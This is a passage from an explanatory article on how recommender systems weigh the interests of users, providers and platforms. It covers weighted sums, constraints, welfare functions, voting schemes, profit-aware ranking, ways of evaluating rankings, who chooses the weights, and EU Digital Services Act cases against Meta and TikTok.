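If the platform serves only its users, A gets all 100 slots and total satisfaction is 86. The platform can give B 40 slots with the smallest loss of satisfaction by showing B's item to the flexible users, which lowers the total to 82. To give B 50 slots, it must also show the item to ten of the other users, and the total falls to 79. Each of B's first 40 slots therefore lowers total satisfaction by 0.1, and each of the next ten lowers it by 0.3.

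The platform could also waste satisfaction by showing B's item to 40 of the users who strongly prefer A. Total satisfaction would be 74, and showing the item to flexible users instead would raise it to 82 without taking any slots from B. As long as flexible users are the first to be shown B's item, any number of slots for B from 0 to 100 is on the Pareto frontier. Finding the frontier prevents waste, but the platform still has to choose a point on it.

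### Weighted sums

The simplest method is to add a bonus, b, to the score of B's item:

score of B's item = predicted satisfaction + b

A bonus between 0.1 and 0.3 shows B to only the 40 flexible users, and a larger one shows it to all 100 users. No bonus guarantees B exactly 50 slots. At exactly 0.3, the two items tie for the other 60 users, so the formula allows B any number of slots from 40 to 100. To give B 50 slots, the platform would need a separate rule for breaking ties, such as showing B to one in six of those 60 users at random.

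The jump from 40 to 100 is so large because the example has only two kinds of user. If tastes vary more smoothly, a slightly larger bonus usually gives B only a few more slots.

To set the bonus, the platform has to decide how much user satisfaction a slot for B is worth, even though the two have no common scale. The bonus may also need changing when the items or predictions change. Suppose A improves its item and the flexible users' satisfaction with it rises from 0.8 to 0.85. A bonus of 0.12, which used to give B 40 slots, now gives it none, even though the platform never decided to be less fair to B.

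An advantage of weights is that a platform can change them quickly. *The New York Times* described an example in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020). Facebook kept secret scores for the quality of news publishers, and these scores normally had little influence on the feed. A few days after the 2020 US election, as false claims of fraud spread, Mark Zuckerberg agreed to give the scores more weight. Posts from CNN and NPR became more visible, and posts from highly partisan pages became less visible. Some employees wanted to keep the change, but Facebook executives said it had always been temporary.

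### Constraints

With a constraint, the platform chooses the number of slots directly, maximising users' satisfaction subject to B getting at least 50 slots, or any other feasible number. When A improves its item, a guarantee of 40 slots still gives B 40 slots, but users lose 6 units of satisfaction instead of 4. A constraint therefore fixes the number of slots and lets the satisfaction users lose for a slot vary, while a weighted sum does the reverse.

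The usual way to solve such a problem is to turn the constraint back into a bonus. If S is users' total satisfaction and x is the number of slots for B, the platform maximises

S + μ(x − 50)

and looks for the value of μ, called the multiplier, at which B gets its 50 slots. In the example, μ is 0.3. This is also the price of the guarantee at the margin, since reducing it by one slot would make users 0.3 units better off. For a guarantee of 30 slots, the multiplier is 0.1. If B would get enough slots anyway, the multiplier is zero and the constraint has no effect on the ranking. *Personal-Agent Mediated Recommendation with Cross-Platform User History* (2026) uses the same principle for a minimum standard of recommendation value.

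A computer can find the multiplier by repeatedly halving a range. *The Power of Linear Programming in Sponsored Listings Ranking* (2024) uses this method for paid listings. It ranks them by their value to the platform plus μ times their relevance, subject to a minimum total relevance. In the 100-user example, the search might start between 0 and 1. A multiplier of 0.5 gives B all the slots, so the next guess is 0.25, which gives B 40. The following guesses, 0.375, 0.3125 and 0.28125, close in on 0.3. No guess gives B exactly 50 slots, so the platform has to break ties here too.

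Users arrive one at a time, and the platform must rank items for each of them before it knows who will come next. Shah, Soni and Chevalier (2017), in *Online Ranking with Constraints*, consider a web portal that owes its publishing partners a certain number of views or clicks. Their method periodically recalculates the multipliers from past traffic and uses them as weights in the ranking score. *Multi-channel Integrated Recommendation with Exposure Constraints* (2023) adjusts the multipliers after every request, according to how much exposure each type of content has left. *Scaling up Ranking under Constraints for Live Recommendations* (2022) saves time by predicting the multipliers instead of solving for them.

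No ranking can satisfy constraints that conflict, such as 60 slots for A and 50 for B when there are only 100. Constraints can also make a poor trade-off hard to see. In the example, users lose 3 units when B goes from 40 slots to 50, almost as much as they lose from the first 40 together. A manager who sees only that B has reached its target of 50 won't notice this, so the multiplier is worth reporting alongside the target.

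A platform can also limit the side effects of a change with a constraint, which engineers call a guardrail. One possible example from 2020 is a set of Facebook experiments called "P(Bad for the World)". According to Roose and colleagues, Facebook had asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, and found that posts with a wide reach were more likely to be considered bad. A team trained a model to predict these answers and demoted posts that users were predicted to consider bad.

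The first version made objectionable posts less visible, but people opened Facebook less often. An internal summary described the results as "good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". The team then tried demoting more posts, but less strongly. This left more objectionable posts in people's feeds but did not reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved it.

The sequence looks like an attempt to reduce harmful posts as far as possible without reducing sessions. A guardrail with no tolerance blocks every change that lowers the protected measure, however much it benefits others. In the 100-user example, such a guardrail on satisfaction would leave B with no slots, while one that allowed a loss of 4 units would let B have 40. Facebook's guardrail also protected engagement rather than user satisfaction.

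Facebook disputes part of this account. A spokesman told Roose and colleagues that the company never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that their sources had no authority to make such decisions. The report shows that Facebook chose the weaker version after sessions fell, but it does not show that a fixed rule required that choice.

### Welfare functions

A welfare function takes the utility of every party and returns one number for the whole outcome. In the example, suppose the parties are the users as a group, whose utility is their total satisfaction, and each of the two providers, whose utility is the number of slots it gets.

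Adding the three utilities gives S + (100 − x) + x, or S + 100. Every slot that B gains is one that A loses, so the two providers' utilities always total 100, however the slots are divided. Maximizing the sum therefore maximizes only S, which gives A every slot.

A "worst-off first" rule maximizes the lowest utility. It gives each provider 50 slots, since any other division would leave one with fewer.

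Another option is to multiply the parties' utilities. Economists call the result the Nash product. It is zero if any party gets nothing, and it favors balanced outcomes without requiring equal ones.

| Slots for B | Users' total satisfaction | Lowest of the three utilities | Product of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 82 | 40 | 196,800 |
| 45 | 80.5 | 45 | 199,238 |
| 50 | 79 | 50 | 197,500 |
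| 100 | 64 | 0 | 0 |

The product is highest when B gets 45 slots. Moving closer to an equal division from there would reduce user satisfaction by a larger percentage than it would increase the product of the providers' slots.

These results depend on how the designer measures utility. If the users' utility is their average satisfaction instead of the total, it is always below 1. The users therefore count as worst off once B has one slot, so the worst-off rule gives B only that slot. The Nash product still gives B 45 slots, because dividing one factor by 100 doesn't change where the product peaks.

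However, the Nash product depends on what counts as zero. If each user could get a satisfaction of 0.5 from a competitor, and the designer counts only what the platform adds to that, the product peaks at 40 slots. The result also depends on who counts as a party. If the designer includes each of the 100 users' satisfaction as a separate factor in the product, along with the two providers' slots, B gets only 7 slots. In this example, these choices make more difference than the choice between the Nash product and the worst-off rule.

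A designer who wants to put the worst-off first must also choose which group to consider. The least satisfied user gets 0.7 when B has 40 slots and 0.6 when B has 50, so prioritising the worst-off user favours 40 slots, while prioritising the worst-off provider favours 50. *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance* (2021) proposes a welfare function with adjustable settings for the weight of users relative to items and for the emphasis on the worse-off members of each group. This function is harder to maximise than user satisfaction alone, because an item's utility depends on all users' rankings at once.

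*P-MMF* (2023) takes a mixed approach, adding users' average utility to λ times the exposure of the worst-off provider. It measures exposure as a share of a maximum set for each provider. If that maximum is 100 slots in the example, any λ above 0.3 gives B exactly 50, because the extra weight stops helping B once its exposure matches A's. An ordinary bonus above 0.3 would have given B all 100.

### Gradient methods

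The methods described so far can all re-rank items that a model has already scored. Designers can also build the compromise into the model during training. Many recommender models learn by gradient descent. The software calculates a loss, which measures how badly the model is doing, and a gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each of the model's settings changed slightly. It then uses the gradient to adjust the settings and reduce the loss. With several aims there are several losses, and a change that reduces one may increase another.

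Wu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *A Multi-objective Optimization Framework for Multi-stakeholder Fairness-aware Recommendation*, use a method that recalculates the weight of each loss at every step. If the gradients are g₁ to gₜ, the software chooses weights α₁ to αₜ that make

‖α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + … + αₜgₜ‖

as small as possible. The bars stand for the length of the combined gradient, and the weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. If the shortest combination has a length above zero, a small step in the opposite direction reduces every loss. If its length is zero, the method has found no small step that would help everyone, so it stops.

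Suppose the model in the 100-user example has one setting for the share of flexible users who see B and another for the share of other users who see B. It starts with 40 slots for B, all among users who strongly prefer A, and a total satisfaction of 74. The method moves B's item towards the flexible users, which benefits both B and the users. It stops when all the flexible users see B, with about 46 slots for B and a total satisfaction of 80.2. If B had started with only 10 badly placed slots, the method would have stopped at about 12 slots and a total of 84.8.

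Both end points are on the Pareto frontier, but they treat B very differently, so the method's starting point helps determine who benefits. Measuring one of the losses in different units would also change where the method stops. Engineers don't have to set weights by hand, but the result still contains a judgment about how much each party should get.

Wu and colleagues applied the method to accuracy and to fairness for both users and providers. For users, they measured how much recommendation quality differed between groups defined by gender or age. For providers, they measured how far the exposure of item groups, defined by genre or popularity, was from a target. They used item groups as proxies because their datasets did not identify providers.

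This approach needs a gradient to improve the ranking, but raising an item's score slightly usually leaves the order unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Wu and colleagues replaced each item's rank with a smooth estimate, based on how far its score is above or below every other item's. A tiny change in score then produces a tiny change in estimated rank.

The table shows some of their results for ten recommendations per user, based on film ratings from 943 people. FairRec is the algorithm that guarantees providers a minimum number of places in users' lists. Accuracy here measures how near the top the system placed films the user was known to like, with a maximum score of 1.

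| | Ordinary model | With FairRec | With the gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.264 | 0.250 | 0.252 |
| Gap in quality between men and women | 1.358 | 1.363 | 0.988 |
| Distance from target exposure for genres | 1.213 | 0.936 | 0.824 |

The gradient method reduced unfairness to users by 27% and to providers by 32%, while accuracy fell by just under 5%. It did better than FairRec on all three measures, though FairRec was not designed to close the gap between men and women. Wu and colleagues describe the accuracy as almost unchanged, but the test used old ratings and nobody saw the new lists, so it is unknown whether users would agree.

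The method doesn't guarantee a point on the frontier in general, because it stops when no small change would improve every objective, and a very different set of recommendations might still improve them all. Wu and colleagues argue that, under mild assumptions, any point where the method stops is on the frontier. They acknowledge that researchers have no agreed way to choose among points on the frontier. They ran the training five times and kept the run whose largest loss was smallest. This is a version of the worst-off rule, and it requires the losses to be on comparable scales.

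### Voting among fairness goals

Another approach is SCRUF-D, a system developed by a team that includes Burke. Software agents representing different fairness goals vote on each user's recommendations alongside an ordinary recommender. *Social Choice for Heterogeneous Fairness in Recommendation* (Aird, Štefancová et al., 2024) tests the system on film ratings and on data from a site where people lend money to small borrowers.

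The lending version had three agents. The first was meant to place a loan of more than $5,000 near the top of users' lists, because such loans have more economic impact but attract fewer lenders. The second was meant to give loans from countries with low funding rates as much useful exposure as other loans, and the third to draw 20% of recommendations from neglected sectors. Each goal defines fairness differently, so a single bonus or constraint would not cover all three.

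When a user arrives, the system first decides which agents get a vote. It considers how far each goal is from its target and how compatible the agent's items are with the user's tastes. Aird and colleagues compared three ways of doing this:

- "Least fair" picks the agent whose goal is furthest from being met and ignores the user's tastes.
- A lottery picks one agent at random, with better odds for agents that have fallen behind and whose items suit the user.
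- A weighted method lets every agent with an unmet goal vote, with more weight for those that would have had better odds in the lottery.

The recommender and the chosen agents then rank the items, and a voting rule combines their lists. Under the Borda rule, an item earns points for its place on each list, multiplied by that list's weight. Suppose there are three songs, with 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third, and the recommender's list has a weight of 0.6 and an agent's list has 0.4. A local song that the recommender ranks last and the agent ranks first earns 0.8 points. The song that the recommender ranks first and the agent ranks second earns 1.6, and the song they rank second and third earns 0.6, so the local song moves up to second place. The Copeland rule compares items in pairs and orders them by how many comparisons they win.

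Aird and colleagues also tried "rescoring", which adds a bonus to the recommender's predicted score for each item an agent wants to promote. This gave the best results on both datasets. On the lending data, it scored above 0.9 out of 1 for overall fairness with no noticeable loss of accuracy. Borda preserved accuracy fairly well but improved fairness less than Copeland or any other method. The least-fair method met the fairness goals well but made recommendations less accurate, because it ignored users' tastes.

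Rescoring is a weighted sum whose weights depend on how well the system has recently met each goal. Its success suggests that SCRUF-D's main strength is its method for setting when each goal counts, and that voting on ranks adds little. Ranks omit how strongly a user prefers one item to another. In the 100-user example, a recommender with 60% of the vote under Borda would place A first for everyone, even the flexible users. If B's agent had 60% instead, B would come first whenever the agent voted, even for users who strongly prefer A.

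Before the agents vote, designers must give each one a definition of fairness, a target and a period over which to measure fairness. They must also choose a voting rule and the recommender's share of the vote. Aird and colleagues call their choice of fairness measures somewhat arbitrary and say they have not yet fully consulted stakeholders. An earlier paper on the system, *Exploring Social Choice Mechanisms for Recommendation Fairness in SCRUF* (2023), assumes that the agents' fairness and compatibility scores are comparable, so voting doesn't remove the need for a common scale.

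All these choices make SCRUF-D laborious to set up. *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* (2026) left it out of its comparisons because it would have needed a separate design for each of four datasets. *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (2026), which plans to use voting for job recommendations, notes that rules based on pairwise majorities favour options with majority support, while Borda gives niche goals a better chance. *Fair Agents* (2026) says researchers still need to settle whether agents should vote at the same time and whether they should see each other's votes. It also says the field lacks a systematic comparison of voting rules across different kinds of recommendation.

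### Ranking for profit

A platform's revenue can enter the ranking in any of these ways. If B's commission is €0.50 higher than A's and the platform values a euro at 0.4 units of user satisfaction, B's item gets a bonus of 0.2, and B gets 40 slots. A fairness bonus of 0.2 would produce the same ranking, so an outsider couldn't tell from the recommendations alone whether the platform was helping a struggling provider or collecting a higher fee.

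Constraints suit a shop that wants to earn more without driving customers away. *Maximizing profit using recommender systems* (2009) proposed maximising expected profit while keeping customers' trust above a fixed level. It assumed that customers keep trusting a shop as long as its recommendations stay close enough to what they would have chosen themselves.

*Price and Profit Awareness in Recommender Systems* (Jannach and Adomavicius, 2017) describes the profit simulation that Burke and colleagues reproduce, which also relies on a constraint, the threshold for predicted ratings. The simulation used real film ratings and gave each film a random profit between $0 and $4, with an average of $2. The system then recommended the ten most profitable films whose predicted ratings were above the threshold.

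In one version, every user buys one of the ten films. Lowering the threshold to 4.5 raises the average profit from about $2 to $3 with almost no loss of accuracy. Lowering it to 4 raises profit by more than 80% in total and reduces accuracy by less than 10%. The shop in this version has no reason to stop lowering the threshold, because customers buy something however bad the recommendations are.

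The peak in profit at 4.5 appears only in the other version, where the chance of a purchase falls exponentially as the predicted rating drops. Below 4.5, the lost sales outweigh the better margins. Ranking by relevance alone earns $1.30 per user, less than any of the profit-aware settings. The exact position of the peak depends on how choosy Jannach and Adomavicius assumed customers to be, so a shop with more patient customers could go lower. The simulation supports the idea that a profit-seeking shop should limit how far it departs from users' preferences, but a real shop should not copy the 4.5 figure.

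Panniello and colleagues tested the idea by emailing recommendations to real customers. Their working paper, *Incorporating Profit Margins into Recommender Systems* (Panniello, Gorgoglione and colleagues, 2014), reports that a profit-based algorithm earned more than one that considered only the content of the products. Customers used the recommendations and bought products at about the same rates under both algorithms, and a survey afterwards found no significant difference in trust. However, the published version, *The impact of profit incentives on the relevance of online recommendations* (Panniello, Hill and Gorgoglione, 2016), reports that balancing accuracy and profit increased purchasing and did not affect trust.

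This is good evidence that a shop can consider its margins without immediately losing customers' trust, but not that customers will tolerate any amount of profit-seeking. The survey also found that people had more trust in recommendations that were more accurate and more diverse, so an algorithm that gave up more accuracy for profit might have earned less trust.

Trust may also take longer to fall than an experiment lasts. In the simulations from *Balancing Consumer and Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2022), strategies that give more weight to profit earn the most at first. After disappointing purchases, customers trust the recommendations less and buy less often, and a strategy that builds trust eventually earns more per period. A company that compared the strategies too early would choose the wrong one. According to the review *Economic Recommender Systems* (2023), most published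 live tests of profit-aware recommendation lasted less than three weeks, including some that reported large gains.

Even if customers keep buying, they may be paying too much. In *Welfare Properties of Profit Maximizing Recommender Systems*, Zhang, Ferreira and colleagues studied this with a video-on-demand service that randomly varied films' prices and positions on the television screen. Price put viewers off less when a film was in a prominent position, so the company could charge more for the films it promoted. The researchers used these results to simulate several recommender systems and calculate consumer surplus, the difference between what people are willing to pay and what they do pay.

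The system that maximised profit left viewers with less surplus than the one that maximised total welfare, but it was no worse for them than several systems in common use. A platform that doesn't rank for profit may still serve its users poorly, so researchers studying how much profit-seeking harms users should state which alternative they are comparing it with.

### Testing the result

The totals in the 100-user example are exact because the example specifies how satisfied everybody would be. A real platform has to estimate the effects of a new ranking, which it can do in three main ways.

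| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying logs | Cheap, and exposes no users to a worse ranking | Says little about items that the old system rarely showed |
| Simulation | Can cover years, including lost trust and departing providers | Depends on assumptions about how people behave |
| Randomised test | Measures what real people do and say | Slow and expensive, and usually too short for long-term effects |

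Researchers who replay logs usually hide some of each user's past choices and check whether the new system would have recommended those items. Wu et al. and Aird et al. both tested accuracy this way. But if the old system gave every slot to A, the log would contain no reactions to B, and the satisfaction of 0.7 among flexible users would be a guess. If the platform had shown B to a random 5% of users, researchers could count each of them as twenty users. This avoids favouring the old ranking, but with 100 users the estimate would be based on only five and would be very imprecise.

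Logs are even less reliable for evaluating effects on providers. Abdollahpouri and colleagues warn that the usual split of user data into training and test sets may not give reliable results for providers. A musician with ten listeners may have only two in the test set, so chance could decide whether a new system seems to help that musician. Burke and colleagues add that most public datasets contain little or no information about providers, which makes it hard to estimate how much each provider would earn.

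A randomised test gives the best evidence on user satisfaction, provided it is large enough. Giving B 40 slots costs users an average of 0.04 each. If satisfaction varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 0.3, a test would need roughly 880 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the loss. But the loss falls entirely on the flexible users, who lose 0.1 each, so a test limited to users whose recommendations would change would need only about 140 in each group.

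Long-term effects are harder to test. *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems* (Jannach, 2022), a survey of the field, gives the example of a hotel site that recommends discounted rooms. Bookings may rise straight away, but profit may suffer. Hotels that are never recommended may eventually leave the site, which a test lasting a few weeks would miss. Companies could track whether customers stay, but Netflix found it difficult to link changes in its recommender to retention, partly because retention was already high and the tests needed very large samples.

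Combining experiments with simulation can help. Zhang and colleagues used a randomised experiment to learn how viewers respond to prices and positions, then simulated rankings that the company had never tried. Their results still depend on a model, but the model's most important numbers came from real behaviour. A platform could use the same approach for provider fairness by showing B to a small random group of users before deciding how many slots to guarantee.

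Even reliable estimates for every party may not show which of two systems is better overall. Burke and colleagues suggest asking experts to compare pairs of results and training a model on their answers. An expert who prefers 40 slots for B over none implicitly values a slot at no less than 0.1 units of satisfaction. If the same expert prefers 40 slots to 50, they value a slot beyond the fortieth at no more than 0.3 units.

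They also suggest measuring how far a system is from the Pareto frontier. The wasteful ranking gives B 40 slots among users who strongly prefer A, for a total satisfaction of 74. With the same number of slots for B, users could have had 8 more units of satisfaction. Alternatively, B could have had 26 more slots without lowering total satisfaction. To combine these two gaps into a single distance, someone has to decide how many slots are worth one unit of satisfaction, which is the same judgment that a weighted sum requires.

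## Who decides how much each interest counts

Every method for combining interests depends on a number that somebody, usually the platform, has to choose. Users, groups of stakeholders and lawmakers can take over part of that choice, but each of these arrangements leaves somebody out.

### The platform

A platform sets the weights by default because it controls the software and the data. Burke and colleagues point out that weighing other parties' interests is standard practice, but that companies are often reluctant to discuss it and label their lists with phrases such as "Recommended for you". The researchers call Spotify unusually open for stating that commercial considerations may influence its recommendations.

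In Spotify's Discovery Mode, for example, an artist or label chooses songs to prioritise, and Spotify's algorithms become more likely to recommend them in personalised listening sessions. Spotify charges a commission on streams of those songs wherever Discovery Mode is active. It says that it recommends only songs listeners will very probably enjoy, and that it takes note when they don't engage with one.

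Listeners can learn from this that money has some influence, but not how much. Suppose a listener has an 80% chance of enjoying one song and a 75% chance of enjoying another, and the second is in Discovery Mode. If the programme adds 2 points to the second song's score, the first still ranks higher. If it adds 10, the second ranks higher. Spotify's description fits both cases. In *Genevieve Capolongo v Spotify* (2025), a proposed class action in New York, a subscriber alleges that hidden commercial influence shaped recommendations that were supposed to reflect her taste.

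In *Dance to My Tune!*, Gambato and Sandrini (2025) examine Discovery Mode with an economic model. In the model, a streaming platform carries music from two labels and wants to pay as little as possible in royalties. Listeners can pick songs themselves, which takes effort, or let the platform choose their background music. The platform favours the cheaper label, but if it does so too much, listeners start choosing for themselves and won't pay as much for the service.

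Discovery Mode gives the platform a discount on royalties, so it can afford to favour the cheaper music more strongly and charge listeners less. Listeners then put more effort into correcting its choices, and the market as a whole becomes less efficient. The promoted label may not benefit either. If the platform already favoured its music, the label may accept a lower royalty only to stop its rival from taking its place. The model shows how Discovery Mode could do harm but doesn't measure the size of that harm, because it assumes that there is only one platform and that people don't anticipate the bias in their background music.

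X discloses more than Spotify by publishing weights, but this doesn't give anyone else a say in setting them. Listeners who object can at least cancel their subscriptions, while a songwriter whose royalties depend on the ranking has much less influence.

### The user

A feed built around users' declared values would let them set some weights themselves. The system in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* uses the 19 basic values from Schwartz's theory. A language model rates how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 to 6. The user gives each value a weight between −1 (show me less) and 1 (show me more). The system multiplies each rating by its weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by the total, keeping tied posts in their original order.

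Here is an invented example for a user who gives caring a weight of 1, tradition 0.5 and power −1.

| Post | Caring | Tradition | Power | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An appeal for a local food bank | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Photos of a village harvest festival | 1 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| A boast about crushing a business rival | 0 | 0 | 5 | −5 |

The model's ratings are about as reliable as those of a single human rater. On 4,562 posts that several people had labelled, the model's ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, while one person's ratings differed from the average of the others by 1.07. Both differences are fairly large on a seven-point scale, which suggests that people often disagree about what a post expresses.

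The researchers tested whether users could recognise feeds ranked by their own values. In March 2025, 141 American X users filled in a questionnaire about their values. They then saw pairs of unlabelled feeds made from the posts in their For You timelines. In each pair, one feed was ranked by a value they held strongly and the other by X's algorithm. They identified the value-ranked feed 76% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The rate was about 90% for caring but only 62% for the freedom to choose one's own actions.

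In July, 250 participants set the weights themselves with sliders. Some could move only one slider, others up to five, and the rest all 19. People who changed one value later recognised their feed 73% of the time, compared with 62% for people who changed more than one. Some participants with all 19 sliders felt overwhelmed, while others complained that five were too few.

The 47 participants who could move every slider mostly chose weights that matched their questionnaire answers, with an average correlation of 0.39. Their new feeds contained noticeably more posts about the welfare of others and only slightly more about status and success.

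These experiments show that people can set weights and see the effect, but not that doing so would make them more satisfied. Participants used the system in a single session, and the researchers measured whether they recognised the effect of their weights, not whether they enjoyed the recommendations. Someone might set the sliders to show more caring and tolerance, recognise the effect, and still be bored by the recommendations after a week.

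Users could also turn down every value they disagree with. The researchers suggest limiting how far anyone can change the prevalence of a value, for example to within some percentile of what other users see. This would keep some opposing values in every feed, but somebody would have to choose the percentile. If the platform chose it, users would control their feeds only within the platform's limits.

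Bluesky offers a less demanding form of control. Since 2023, anyone has been able to build a ranking algorithm, called a custom feed, and share it with other users. In *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026) report that Bluesky has more than 45 million users and 100,000 custom feeds. They analysed 88,302 of these feeds and interviewed 24 feed builders and two developers of feed-building tools.

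Some creators of custom feeds on Bluesky wanted to provide a useful service such as a news feed, while others wanted to build a community around a hobby or profession. Almost all depended on unpaid work, and some paid for servers themselves. They received little feedback and had less detailed data than Bluesky about how people used their feeds. Few had the technical skill to build a powerful recommender, and most custom feeds look for keywords. Users can therefore choose from a huge number of algorithms, but few of these algorithms can compete with a large platform's personalised ranking.

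One exception is For You, a Bluesky feed that recommends posts liked by people whose likes resemble the user's own (Willison, 2026). Its creator, a volunteer, runs it from a gaming PC in a living room. About 72,000 people use it, which is only 0.16% of Bluesky's users.

Older figures also suggest that most people did not seek out other algorithms. According to *Bluesky* (2024), only about 139,000 of 5 million users had publicly liked a custom feed, though more may have used one, since bookmarks are private. Researchers who run their own feeds may provide better evidence. *Paper Skygest* (2026), which describes a feed that recommends academic papers, points out that such researchers can test algorithms on Bluesky's users without partnering with the company.

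Even perfect user controls could not address harms to people other than the user. If a user chooses a feed full of abuse aimed at a local teacher, the teacher has no control over that feed. Overriding the user's settings to protect the teacher would not be paternalistic.

The same problem arises when each person causes a little harm, as in the earlier example of the single-use plastic product. A shopper who controls only their own recommendations still does better by choosing the plastic, because avoiding it would barely reduce the total waste. To prevent the waste, shoppers need a rule that applies to all of them.

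Providers don't get a say in how much their interests count either. On Bluesky, a post can appear in a custom feed because it contains a certain word, and its author may not know that the feed exists.

### Stakeholders together

A platform could instead ask the affected groups to agree on definitions and weights. Researchers have tried parts of this process with Kiva, a non-profit website where people lend small sums to borrowers around the world. For *The Many Faces of Fairness* (2023), Smith, Buhayh and colleagues interviewed 23 Kiva employees about fairness in loan recommendations. The employees pursued fairness in many ways, some of which conflicted, and gave some stakeholders higher priority than others.

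The lending goals used to test SCRUF-D can conflict. The goal of promoting large loans would favor a $6,000 loan from a country where most loans get funded, but the goal of helping underfunded countries would move other loans ahead of it. Both goals are reasonable, and calling them both "fairness" doesn't settle how much each should count.

Kiva's employees know a lot about borrowers and lenders, but asking them is not a substitute for asking either group. Smith, Satwani and colleagues spoke to providers directly for *Recommend Me?* (2024). In four focus groups, content creators and dating app users described how platforms had treated them unfairly, then helped to design measures of fairness. Speaking to providers is a better way to find out what they care about, but agreeing on a measure doesn't determine how much weight it gets against user satisfaction.

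Lee, Kusbit and colleagues went further in *WeBuildAI* (2019), where stakeholders helped set the priorities of an algorithm for distributing donated food. They worked with a non-profit whose volunteers carry food from donors to organisations that serve people in need. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each built models of their own priorities, for instance by choosing between pairs of possible recipients, such as one that was closer and one that served a poorer area.

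The models then voted on where each donation should go, using the Borda rule. Participants felt that their models represented their beliefs, and the researchers found that the process made the decision-making and the distribution of food fairer. The participants also decided how much each group's votes should count, and gave the largest share to the non-profit's staff.

This was a promising case because everyone involved wanted to get food to people who needed it. Listeners, musicians and shareholders have less in common, and it is harder to decide how to represent them. Suppose a streaming service has 1 million listeners and 10,000 musicians. If everyone gets one vote, musicians have about 1% of the total. If the two groups get equal weight, each musician has 100 times as much influence as each listener. Neither system is obviously fair, and whoever chooses between them may largely decide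 the result.

Participation also takes time, so a musician with a manager is more likely to take part than one with two other jobs. Even a representative group has little power if the company can ignore its answer. Burke and colleagues cite research on industry practice finding that people who build these systems usually have little freedom to consult stakeholders widely, even when they think it would be valuable.

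### The law

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives platforms duties that they cannot simply ignore. Four of its articles matter most for recommender systems.

| Article | Applies to | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Online platforms | Explain the main ranking parameters and the reasons for their relative importance, and make it easy to switch between any available versions |
| 34 | Very large services | Assess systemic risks, including those the recommender system creates |
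| 35 | Very large services | Reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures |
| 38 | Very large services | Offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling |

None of these articles sets a weight for any interest. Article 27 requires an explanation of why some parameters matter more than others, but not their numerical weights. Article 38 lets users leave a profiled feed but gives them no control over how it works. Articles 34 and 35 come closest to setting a weight, because they may require a platform to change its ranking if that ranking poses a serious risk to interests such as public health or the protection of children.

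A Dutch case tested how easy it must be to leave a profiled feed. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta in September 2025, shortly before a national election. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) describes the group's complaint that Facebook and Instagram users had trouble finding the feed without profiling, and that the apps switched them back to the profiled feed whenever they reopened the app or moved between certain sections.

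On 2 October, the District Court of Amsterdam found that Meta had breached Articles 27 and 38. It ordered the company to make the option easy to find and to remember each Dutch user's choice. Meta argued that the changes would take six to twelve months, but made them on 6 January 2026. About 4% of users couldn't see them until at least mid-March, which Meta attributed to technical problems.

The Court of Appeal Amsterdam upheld the ruling on 10 March in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. The judges treated users' freedom to gather information as part of freedom of expression, and held that the matter remained urgent after the election. Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court. The order covers only users in the Netherlands, although it could influence how courts elsewhere in the EU interpret the law.

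The ruling protects a choice but doesn't ensure that people are better off. In the experiment during the 2020 US election, showing posts in chronological order had no measurable effect on polarization. Fabbri also asks whether people will use their new controls. If most don't, the platform's profiled ranking will still determine what they see.

The European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, has focused on risk. In February 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay and personalised recommendations were addictive. A TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In July, the Commission made similar preliminary findings about Facebook and Instagram.

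A third case, announced on 6 November, deals more directly with ranking. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes "rabbit holes", in which the feed shows more and more videos about sadness, isolation or body image to people who watch them. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators studied internal documents and about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They concluded that TikTok's efforts to vary the feed were ineffective and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while.

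The Commission wants TikTok to base its recommendations on what users explicitly say they want, instead of on signals such as how long they watch. This would give stated preferences legal priority over revealed ones. In September, the Commission also proposed the KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from relying only on engagement when they recommend content to children.

TikTok had already assessed the risk, as Article 34 requires. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* why this assessment is hard to check. TikTok gave one rating to a broad category that includes excessive use, repeated exposure and social comparison. It rated the risk as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them.

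TikTok supported the lower rating partly with figures on how many rule-breaking videos it had removed. But its main safeguard against rabbit holes is meant to interrupt runs of videos that the rules allow, so the removal figures can't show whether someone who has just watched four sad videos will get a fifth. Under Article 34, the company that benefits from the ranking is the first to judge its risk, so outsiders need evidence that measures that risk.

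Enforcement has been slow. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie counts the November announcement as the fifth preliminary finding against TikTok and says far-reaching consequences have yet to follow (*EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch*, 2026). TikTok can still examine the evidence and reply. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission's latest findings against Meta, on 3 December, concerned scam advertisements, not the ranking of posts.

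The law also leaves some people out. EU rules don't directly protect users in other countries, and none of the four articles guarantees little-known musicians any exposure.

### Regulators and lawful speech

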